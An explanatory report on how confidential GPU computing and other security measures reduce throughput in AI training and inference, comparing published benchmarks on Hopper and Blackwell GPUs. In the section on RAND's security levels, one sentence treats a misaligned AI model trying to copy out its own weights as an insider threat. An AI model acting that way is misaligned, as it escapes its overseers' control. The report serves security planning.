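# The throughput cost of security measures in large-scale AI training and inference

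## What is being protected in an AI cluster, and how is the cost measured?

An AI cluster is a group of servers, joined by fast networks, on which a company trains AI models or runs trained models for users (inference). The cluster holds three kinds of valuable material: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the training data, and users' prompts and answers. Security measures protect this material by encrypting data, checking memory accesses, confining programs or closing off networks. These measures take computing time that the cluster could spend on training or on answering users, and the output lost this way is their throughput cost.

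### The path of a prompt and of a training step

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone receives requests from outside. The computing zone trains and runs models, the storage zone keeps data sets and saved models, and the management zone schedules jobs and monitors the other three.

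A typical server in the computing zone has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package. A PCIe link connects the CPU to each GPU, and NVLink, a faster link made by NVIDIA, connects the GPUs to one another within a server or rack. Network cards connect the server to others over InfiniBand or Ethernet. These networks often use RDMA, which transfers data directly between two machines' memories without involving their processors.

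A prompt enters through a gateway in the access zone and goes to a server. The server's CPU turns the text into tokens (pieces of words) and copies them over PCIe to the GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes the two phases that follow. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. The GPU keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in its memory, in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

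The CPU directs all of this work. Each command it sends to run a function on the GPU is called a kernel launch, and a single step can need hundreds of them. After each decode step, the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU over PCIe. Decode therefore moves only a few kilobytes per token between CPU and GPU, but in many small messages.

In a training step, the CPU reads examples from storage, groups them into a batch and copies them to the GPUs. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for the whole batch. In the backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, the GPUs trace the error back through the layers and compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change for each weight. A small update then changes the weights. The system periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage.

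Large models need many GPUs at once, and engineers divide the work in four main ways:

- Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different examples. The GPUs add up their gradients at every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which then exchange results at every layer.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. It places the sub-networks on different GPUs.
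- Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs and passes results from one to the next.

Most of these methods rely on collective operations, in which many GPUs combine or redistribute data. The most common is the all-reduce, which leaves every GPU with the sum of all contributions. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual version, in which the GPUs form a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradients into chunks and sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and sends the result on. With N GPUs, each GPU holds one fully summed chunk after N − 1 steps, and another N − 1 steps copy the summed chunks to every GPU, so three GPUs need four steps and eight need fourteen. If the links are encrypted, every step includes encryption at one end and decryption at the other.

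Adding chips to a job shortens its computation but adds communication. *How to Scale Your Model* calls a job "communication bound" once communication takes longer than computation. Adding more chips then raises throughput much less, and anything that slows the links between chips reduces throughput almost directly.

### Where the data lies readable, and who might read it

Companies routinely encrypt disks and outside connections, but computation needs unencrypted data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study from the company Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out that prompts, answers, the KV cache and the weights are readable in host memory and on the links during ordinary inference. The table lists the main places where data is readable during inference and training.

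| Place | Readable material on an unprotected server |
|---|---|
| CPU memory | Prompts, answers, training batches, weights during loading |
| PCIe link | The same material on its way to or from the GPU |
| GPU memory | Weights, KV cache, gradients |
| NVLink | Partial results and gradients |
| Network between servers | Gradients, weight updates, checkpoints |
| Storage | Training data and saved weights, if the disks are not encrypted |

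Several kinds of attacker could reach these places. An outside intruder has to break in through software or stolen passwords. A cloud operator controls the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines. An insider already has legitimate access. Another customer on the same hardware may escape from a virtual machine or find data left in uncleared GPU memory. A state can combine all these routes with physical access and supply-chain tampering. Guo and Tomlinson add that the honest parties also distrust one another. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from code that their customers bring in.

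The research organisation RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they embody the computing power, data and methods that went into a model. A thief who has them needs little more than the hardware to run it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them out takes time, which gives the defender a chance to notice. RAND defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these definitions and adds a separate scale for research ideas, since a company might want strong protection for its weights and less for its methods.

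| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
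| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's list for SL4 includes confidential computing, which protects data while a machine works on it, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for production use. So these measures appear only at levels where the defender expects a state to attack. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The levels remain in use, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider.

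### Five kinds of protection

The protections with a possible effect on throughput fall into five groups:

- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU works as a TEE together with a protected virtual machine. It is aimed mainly at the cloud operator and at other customers.
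- Encrypted links guard data in transit between chips and between servers against anyone who can tap the connection.
- Memory safety comes from programming languages and checks that stop a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. Intruders often exploit such errors to take over a machine.
- A sandbox limits what a program can reach on its host and network. Operators use sandboxes for code that they do not trust, including code written by AI agents.
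- Network isolation cuts a cluster off from outside networks, or sets an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time.

The groups overlap. For example, NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the PCIe link and, on Blackwell GPUs, NVLink as well. Data inside the GPU package stays unencrypted, so the design relies on the package being hard to probe.

### Throughput, latency and two ways to state a loss

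Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, such as tokens per second for inference or steps per hour for training. Latency is how long one user waits. Inference studies usually split it into the time to first token, which depends mostly on prefill, and the time per output token, which depends on decode.

Confidential mode can affect latency and throughput very differently, so a latency figure cannot substitute for a throughput figure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 requests in progress at all times. Confidential mode raised the median time to first token from 2.9 to 20.8 seconds, a factor of seven, but lowered throughput by only 13%, from 0.97 to 0.84 requests per second. The protected server had reached its capacity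 at that load, while the unprotected one still had room. With the smaller model Mistral-7B, also at 32 requests, the median time to first token was 19% shorter in confidential mode even though throughput was lower.

Authors express the throughput cost in two main ways. Throughput loss is the share of output that disappears when the operator switches a protection on:

throughput loss = (output without it − output with it) / output without it

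The slowdown factor, s, is the time a job takes with the protection divided by the time it takes without it. A job that takes s times as long produces 1/s of the output per hour, so the throughput loss is 1 − 1/s.

| Slowdown factor | Extra time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 1.13 | 13% | 11.5% |
| 1.50 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 2.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3.03 | 203% | 67.0% |

A slowdown can be reported as extra time or as lost throughput, and the two percentages are close when the slowdown is small but far apart when it is large. Asad and Grunseid report a training slowdown of 1.13 as "13%", which is the extra time; the throughput loss is about 11.5%. Lee and colleagues report that protected training on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as unprotected training after tuning, a throughput loss of 67%. Wang and colleagues divide the gap in throughput by the protected figure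 instead of the unprotected one, so they report 17.7% for Mistral-7B, which ran at 1,239 tokens per second with protection and 1,459 without. The throughput loss is about 15%. The published figures of "13%", "17.7%" and "3.03×" are therefore not all on the same scale.

### Fixed costs and costs per byte

A single percentage also doesn't show how the throughput loss changes with the workload. Some protections add a fixed time to each step, for instance because every command to the GPU takes longer. If a protection adds 2 milliseconds to a step with 4 milliseconds of work, the step takes 6 milliseconds and throughput falls by 33%. If the operator processes more requests together, so that the step has 38 milliseconds of work, it takes 40 milliseconds and throughput falls by 5%.

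Overhead per byte, by contrast, remains the same share of the step when computation and transfers grow together. Suppose a step takes 40 milliseconds, including 10 for transfers between GPUs, and encryption makes each byte take 12% longer. The step grows by 1.2 milliseconds, which reduces throughput by 2.9%. If the operator doubles the batch, and computation and transfers both double, the step takes 80 milliseconds and encryption adds 2.4, so the loss is still 2.9%. To reduce it, engineers have to send fewer bytes or run more of the transfers while the GPUs are computing.

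On an NVIDIA B200 GPU, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time for one kernel launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Their test with a small language model needed about 185 launches per decode step, so this fixed delay added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to each step. With eight requests in the batch, the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, which reduced throughput by about a third. They project that the extra time would fall towards 15% at the batch sizes of commercial services, a throughput loss of 13%. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells inference inside TEEs, found that the loss also shrank with longer requests. On one B300 GPU, it fell from 22% with 128-token prompts and answers to 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

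Security measures can add a fixed delay to the start of each transfer between GPUs and also increase the time per byte. Many small transfers are then slowed more than a few large ones of the same total size.

### Why the two runs must match

Throughput depends on the GPU model, the driver, the serving software, the batch size, the prompt length and the state of the machine. If any of these differs between a protected and an unprotected run, the measured change in throughput includes the effect of that difference as well as the effect of the protection. Only paired runs on the same machine, with nothing changed except the protection, isolate the protection's effect on throughput.

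Asad and Grunseid changed only the GPU's confidential computing setting and the type of virtual machine, and kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same. An early run without these controls showed an overhead of 16% for a workload whose true overhead was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state where it reported full use but ran slower. After that, the researchers restarted the machine before each measurement.

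Pairing does not remove chance variation. Single runs in Asad and Grunseid's study varied by about 2 percentage points, and in one test the protected system was 2% faster. For their main result, they ran each mode five times in each of two sessions and measured losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. Verma and Drean also changed only the protection, but they mostly ran each mode once, so their differences of one or two points mean little. Wang and colleagues used the same type of Google Cloud machine for both modes but do not say whether it was the same physical machine. Their 15% loss is too large to be explained by the variation Asad and Grunseid saw, though part of it could come from differences between two machines.

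## How does a confidential GPU work, and which steps become slower?

In confidential mode, a job runs in two protected areas, the GPU and a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so that the host system cannot read it. NVIDIA assumes an attacker may control the host operating system, the hypervisor and the PCIe link, so the two areas encrypt the data and commands they exchange. Work inside the GPU runs at close to normal speed, and on a single GPU nearly all the lost time comes from these exchanges.

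### Start-up

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the design. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, list the steps that prepare a GPU for confidential work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in many details. These researchers from IBM and Ohio State University added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers on an H100 and observed the closed-source software from outside. Start-up runs as follows:

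1. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. Several small control processors on the GPU start in turn. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on their firmware before running it, and records a fingerprint (a hash) of the firmware and settings. This is called measured boot.
3. A firewall closes the protected part of the GPU's memory and most of its control registers to the host. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions as an attacker might, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error.
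4. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which gives both sides a shared secret without sending it over the link. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
5. A checking program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed list of the fingerprints. It verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values from NVIDIA. Only then can programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, run on the GPU.

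According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event and adds no delay to individual requests. Start-up time, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, therefore matters mostly to operators who restart machines often.

### Why arithmetic stays near full speed

A GPU can only compute on unencrypted data, so NVIDIA left the GPU's memory unencrypted and made most of it a protected region that the host cannot read. Copy engines, the hardware units that move data in and out of GPU memory, encrypt any data that leaves the region. Once a computing unit has accessed the region, the GPU blocks that unit from all memory outside it, so a program cannot leak data by writing it elsewhere.

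Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that they do, but it includes no test of one because no cloud provider then offered them in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, who tested Blackwell GPUs, describe the memory as unencrypted.

The best evidence on speed comes from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study from the confidential-computing company Phala. On a B300 GPU, a large matrix multiplication ran at 1,573.7 trillion operations per second without protection and 1,569.8 trillion with it, a drop of about 0.2%. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, using 6.4 GB of weights already in GPU memory, took 0.1% longer with protection.

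In a separate test, memory bandwidth fell from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, a loss of about 9%. Decode depends heavily on memory speed, so a loss of that size would matter if it appeared in real workloads. The chain of multiplications showed no such loss. Yin and Wang ran their B300 tests only once, so the 9% may be specific to that run or to the test program.

### Copying data to the GPU

On an unprotected server, the GPU reads data directly from the host's memory while the CPU does other work. In confidential mode it cannot read the private memory of the virtual machine. The data instead goes through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both sides can reach:

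1. The CPU encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, and computes a tag that exposes any tampering.
2. It places the encrypted data and the tag in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them over PCIe.
4. The engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to the protected region.

Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and the check fails. Copies from the GPU to the CPU take the same route in reverse. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a direct route with encryption in hardware, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still supported only bounce buffers.

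The CPU does its share of the encryption in software. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that large copies reached about 10 GB/s, and encryption used about 77% of one processor core. Their figures imply that a 4 KB copy took about 31 microseconds (µs), with only about 3 of them spent on encryption. Most of the delay for a small copy therefore comes from preparation and handling, which faster encryption would not shorten.

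Yin and Wang measured the drop in bandwidth on a B300. In the table below, a CUDA context is the set of memory and command queues that a program holds on the GPU.

| Copy | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Bandwidth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the GPU, one context | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 20% |
| From the GPU, one context | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 21% |
| To the GPU, best result with several processes | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s | 62% |
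| From the GPU, best result with several processes | 57.4 GB/s | 40.0 GB/s | 70% |

Programmers usually speed up copies by spreading them over several streams, which are command queues within one context. In confidential mode on another Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang found that bandwidth stayed at about 5 GB/s however many streams they used. With 24 contexts, it rose to about 35 GB/s. They conclude that all traffic in a context has to queue for a small, fixed set of secure copy channels. NVIDIA's operations guide, which they quote, also links the maximum number of contexts to a limit on these channels.

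The same limit would explain why bandwidth to the GPU fell from 10.2 GB/s with one CPU thread to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen when Asad and Grunseid added threads within one context. Using more contexts can help, but creating eight of them took Yin and Wang 5.2 seconds.

Yin and Wang also tested whether the CPU's encryption speed limits bandwidth. Disabling the CPU's basic encryption instructions reduced combined two-way bandwidth from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Disabling only the wider, faster versions reduced it by 3.4%. Hardware support for encryption is therefore essential, but even faster CPU encryption would probably increase bandwidth only slightly.

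Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) also measured slow copies in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*. Data movement took up to 19.7 times as long, and encryption reached only 3.36 GB/s. These figures are worse than Phala's, and the size of the penalty clearly depends on the machine and the type of copy.

The slowdown also depends on the type of host memory. Programmers normally prefer pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode slowed copies from pinned memory on a B300 from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Copies from ordinary memory, which are normally slower, fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s and so became the faster option. They suspect that NVIDIA has not yet optimised the pinned route for confidential mode.

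Low bandwidth mainly slows model loading and any system that moves the KV cache between CPU and GPU. Decode sends so little data that the fixed delay of each exchange matters much more than bandwidth.

### Launching a kernel

To launch a kernel on an unprotected server, the CPU writes commands to a buffer in its own memory and signals the GPU, which fetches them. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read that buffer, so the CPU has to send the commands through an encrypted channel.

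Gu and colleagues traced one such channel in the driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. The driver encrypts a list of commands and puts it in a bounce buffer. A short command sequence, loaded onto the GPU by the driver during start-up, decrypts a second sequence, which decrypts the actual commands and starts them on a copy engine. The GPU then reports completion through an encrypted counter that the driver keeps checking. An unprotected GPU does not need several of these steps.

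Ordinary kernel launches go through closed-source parts of CUDA, so Gu and colleagues could only infer that the launches follow a similar route.

Two company studies timed launches on Blackwell GPUs:

| Operation | GPU | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| Wait for the GPU, without a launch | B200 | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
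| Launch, many in a row | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | Verma and Drean |
| Launch and wait for the result | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs | Verma and Drean |

The added delay is about 12 µs per launch on the B200 and 19 µs on the B300. The test programs and the unprotected times both differed, so the gap between the two GPUs may not be due to hardware. Yang and colleagues found launches up to 5.31 times slower, which is in the same range.

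The delay also grows when several GPUs work together in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch with eight B200s. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode on Blackwell but not on the older Hopper generation, and they could not explain why.

The source of the delay within the system is less clear. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypted messages to the GPU System Processor, the GPU's main control processor, and cite Gu and colleagues in support. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the part of the driver inside the operating system's kernel, while CUDA handles launches in a separate, closed component. The 12 µs measurement holds even if Asad and Grunseid's explanation is wrong. Verma and Drean observed that most of the delay came from preparation before the encryption.

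Programs can avoid most launches with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU commands that the CPU replays with a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote an artificial decode step with about 181 launches. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds (ms). When they recorded the whole step as one graph, it took 2.50 ms without confidential mode and 2.59 ms with it.

### Reading back a token

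At the end of each decode step, the CPU needs the new token to plan the next step. Serving software usually copies the token from the GPU asynchronously, so the CPU can request it, prepare the next step while the GPU finishes the current one, and collect the token later.

In confidential mode, the token has to pass through the bounce buffer and be decrypted by the CPU. Yin and Wang found that a copy requested as asynchronous in this mode blocks the CPU thread until the transfer is complete, and the software receives no error or warning. A 32-byte copy from the GPU took about 40 µs, compared with 17 µs without protection, and spreading such copies over sixteen streams made no difference.

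A delay of 40 µs is small compared with a decode step of several milliseconds, but Verma and Drean explain that most of the harm comes from when it occurs. If the scheduling thread is waiting for the copy to finish, it cannot launch the next step, and the GPU runs out of work. Asad and Grunseid saw this in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. With 64 concurrent requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell by 39%.

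### A worked example

In the small-model test that Asad and Grunseid ran on a B200 with eight requests at once, confidential mode cut throughput by a third. The test used vLLM, another open-source serving program, and the model Qwen3.5-9B. Each decode step yields one token per request, so the step times follow from the throughput, which was 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it:

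- without protection, 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms per step
- in confidential mode, 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms per step
- extra time per step, 6.79 − 4.51 = 2.28 ms
- equivalent number of launches, 2.28 ms / 12 µs = 190

Asad and Grunseid's own figure of about 185 launches matches the unrounded delay of 12.25 µs. They argue that this many launches is plausible because vLLM splits each decode step at every attention layer (the layers that relate each token to earlier ones) and launches the pieces separately, rather than recording the whole step as one graph. Encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time, so they conclude that the number of launches determines the loss.

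### What slows vLLM most?

Yin and Wang also studied vLLM on a Blackwell GPU, but they traced the loss to small copies from the CPU to the GPU and found that launches do not explain it.

| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | B200 | B300 |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Requests at once | 8 | 128 |
| Time per token, unprotected | 4.51 ms | 21.5 ms |
| Time per token, confidential mode | 6.79 ms | 30.2 ms |
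| Throughput loss | 33% | 26% |
| Method | Timed single launches, then calculated | Profiled the software's calls, then patched vLLM |
| Main cause | Number of launches | Small allocate-and-copy calls |

Before each decode step, vLLM sends the GPU several short lists of indices. It allocates new memory for each list and then copies the data. Yin and Wang recorded 1,138 of these calls. The average call took 31.7 µs without protection and 1,389 µs in confidential mode, 44 times as long. The slowdown in these calls accounted for 1.545 of the 1.561 seconds that confidential mode added to the test. vLLM makes six of them per step, which adds about 8.1 ms, close to the measured increase of 8.7 ms per token.

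The evidence that confidential mode does not slow launches is weaker. Yin and Wang's chain of 96,000 multiplications ran at normal speed, but they had recorded it as one CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with a single launch, so the test cannot show the slowdown from many launches. They also report, without figures, that running without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected systems equally. Other measurements contradict this. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, the slowdown factor rose from 1.50 with graphs to 1.94 without them. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead.

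Copying also may not take up most of the 1,389 µs. Copies into memory that vLLM had already allocated took only 1.2 times as long as normal. A patch that reused memory brought no improvement, which suggests that fresh allocation was not the problem. Merging two of the copies saved about 1 ms per token.

Turning off overlapped scheduling in vLLM made much more difference. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still being sent to the CPU. Without this overlap, the time per token in confidential mode fell from 31.1 to 26.9 ms, within 0.4 ms of an unprotected server with the same setting. The slow calls probably spend most of their time waiting for other transfers or GPU work, and the profiler counts the wait as part of the copy.

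Asad and Grunseid's explanation also has gaps. They derived the number of launches from the lost time and did not publish a separate count from vLLM. Their figure of 12 µs of added time per launch does not fit all their data, since 181 launches in their artificial decode step added 3.71 ms, or about 20 µs each. In SGLang, they themselves attribute the largest losses to the blocked readback.

The difference in load could explain much of this disagreement. With eight requests, the GPU finishes a step in under 5 ms, so a 2.3 ms delay in sending commands is hard to hide. With 128 requests, each step takes the GPU more than 20 ms, which gives the CPU time to send further launches in advance. Even if none of the delay were hidden, 185 launches at 12 µs would explain only about a quarter of the 8.7 ms that Yin and Wang observed, so launches are unlikely to be the main cause at high load. Their profile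 does not cover eight requests, where launches could well be the main cause. NVIDIA states that launch delay is "often the larger factor" for inference, but it has not published measurements that separate launches from blocked copies.

A direct test would use one machine, one model and one version of vLLM, and raise the load from 8 to 128 requests. At each load, the researchers would test two changes separately. The first would record the whole decode step as one graph, which would remove most launches but none of the copies. The second would turn off the overlap between steps, so that the copies no longer held up other work, without changing the launches. Comparing each result with an unprotected server under the same settings would show whether launches or copies caused more of the slowdown at that load.

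They would also need to count the launches and copies, which is difficult in confidential mode. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in that mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A development mode re-enables the counters, but Asad and Grunseid found that tracing launches in the GPU's debug mode adds overhead. Researchers would therefore have to count operations in one run and measure throughput in another.

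## How much throughput does confidential inference lose?

Published figures for the throughput lost to confidential inference range from about 1% to nearly 60%. The largest differences depend on whether engineers had adapted the serving software to confidential mode, how much work the GPU did in each step, and whether the model stayed in GPU memory. Some of the spread also comes from differences in how studies ran their tests and expressed the loss.

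### Results on Hopper GPUs

In an early benchmark, the loss was below 7% for typical queries. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models in vLLM on an H100 and on an H200, a later Hopper GPU with more and faster memory. They measured the speed of a single request and the highest number of requests per second. Three of the five authors worked at Phala. The table gives the throughput losses; a negative value means the protected run was slightly faster.

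| Model | H100, one request | H100, full load | H200, one request | H200, full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.1% | −0.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The larger models lost less because they took longer to generate each token. On the H100, confidential mode raised the time per token from 7.6 to 8.1 ms for the 8B model and from 14.3 to 15.0 ms for the 14B model. The added delay was similar in both cases, so it was a smaller share of the 14B model's time. The 70B model, which the researchers compressed to fit on one GPU, took about 400 ms per token, so a delay of that size was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Its near-zero loss therefore reflects an unusually slow setup, and a faster 70B service could lose more.

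*Confidential LLM Inference*, a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, found throughput losses of 4.4 to 7.5% for Llama 2 7B on one H100, with smaller losses at larger batches and longer prompts. The tests compared a confidential and an ordinary type of virtual machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so other differences between the machines could account for part of the loss. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study, which compares Intel's processors favourably with GPUs for some small jobs.

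Later Hopper tests found larger losses. Wang and colleagues measured about 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with prompts and answers of 128 tokens, and reported a throughput overhead of 63% at the smallest batch and 35% at the largest, 64 requests. These percentages are probably extra time rather than lost throughput. If the server had lost 35% of its output, each token would have taken 54% longer, but *ENCLAVEX* reported an increase of only 35%. If the percentages are extra time, the throughput losses are 39% and 26%.

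Schambach and colleagues stored the weights in 8 bits. This shortens each decode step, so the fixed delays probably made up a larger share of it. They also used a version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, older than the one Verma and Drean found to work well in confidential mode. Two of the four authors work at Scontain, which makes the confidential-computing software in the tested system. That software added no measurable delay to inference.

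The choice of engine also mattered in an academic study, *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), which reports an overhead of 1 to 13% for vLLM and 3 to 66% for SGLang. SGLang often did better than vLLM in companies' Blackwell tests, but those companies used versions adapted to confidential mode.

### Moving models and caches in and out of the GPU

Confidential mode makes large copies to the GPU several times slower, so a server loses more throughput when it keeps moving models or cached data. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used one H100 to serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with only one in GPU memory at a time. A scheduler collected requests for each model and swapped the models in and out.

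In 20-minute runs, the unprotected system completed 45 to 70% more requests per second than the protected one, so confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the protected system completed about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one 70%. With an 80-second deadline, both completed more than 90%.

Slow loading caused this loss, since both systems processed requests at the same rate once a model was in memory. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference, mainly because it was waiting for models to load. The three models add up to about 60 GB, so the 80 GB GPU could probably have held all of them, though with less room for large batches. The result applies to servers that must swap models often and is weak evidence about a service that keeps one model loaded.

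Offloading causes a similar problem. An operator whose model is too large for the GPU can keep part of it in CPU memory and copy it over when needed. Park and Thans found that this method had a throughput overhead of more than 150% in confidential mode. Throughput cannot fall by more than 100%, so this figure must measure something other than the share of throughput lost. If it is extra time, throughput falls by more than 60%.

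When the KV cache outgrows GPU memory, the software can either move part of it to CPU memory and fetch it back later, or discard that part and recompute it. Park and Thans found that in confidential mode, moving the cache could take up to 50% longer per request than recomputing it. When Yin and Wang restored about 1.1 GB of cache for each request on a B300, the time to first token rose from 405 to 935 ms.

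*PipeLLM* (2024) describes a system that predicts which data the GPU will request next and encrypts it in advance. The system kept the throughput loss below 19.6% on an H100 for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters.

### Results on Blackwell GPUs

Four companies have published inference benchmarks for Blackwell data-centre GPUs. In the table, "adapted engine" means serving software modified for confidential mode, for instance so that its scheduler no longer waits for each token to reach the CPU. Load is the number of concurrent requests unless given as a rate.

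| Measured by | GPUs | Model | Load | Engine | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, number not given | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 | Adapted SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean (Tinfoil) | B300 | Best published result | Not given | Adapted engine | About 1% |
| Verma and Drean (Tinfoil) | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6 | 1 to 128 | Standard vLLM | 30–57% |
| Yin and Wang (Phala) | 1 B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | Standard vLLM | 1.1% |
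| Yin and Wang (Phala) | 1 B300 | Four Qwen and Gemma models | 128 where stated | Standard vLLM | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid (Confidential.ai) | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | Adapted SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (Confidential.ai) | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | Adapted SGLang | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid (Confidential.ai) | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, but only two of the fourteen combinations of load and prompt length in its table reach 98%. The average loss is 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA does not state how many times it repeated each run or how many GPUs it used, though it must have used at least two because the model's weights alone need about 400 GB. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option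 that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If this option would have made the baseline faster, the loss against the best unprotected setup is larger than the table shows.

Verma and Drean mostly report the added delay per token. It was about 1% with an adapted engine, about 30% with standard vLLM under heavy load, and more than 100% with few requests. If throughput is inversely proportional to the time per token, these delays correspond to throughput losses of about 1%, 23% and more than 50%. Their throughput figures for Kimi K2.6 are not fully consistent. For a single request on eight GPUs, the loss is 48% when calculated from one table and 54% from another.

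Yin and Wang's 1.1% figure comes from a test that sent 1.19 requests per second, which both servers could handle, so it doesn't show how much capacity protection removes. A server that could handle 2 requests per second without protection and 1.5 with it would have lost a quarter of its capacity, but at 1.19 requests per second it would still complete nearly all of them in both modes. The same engine lost 13 to 28% in the tests that kept the GPU busy.

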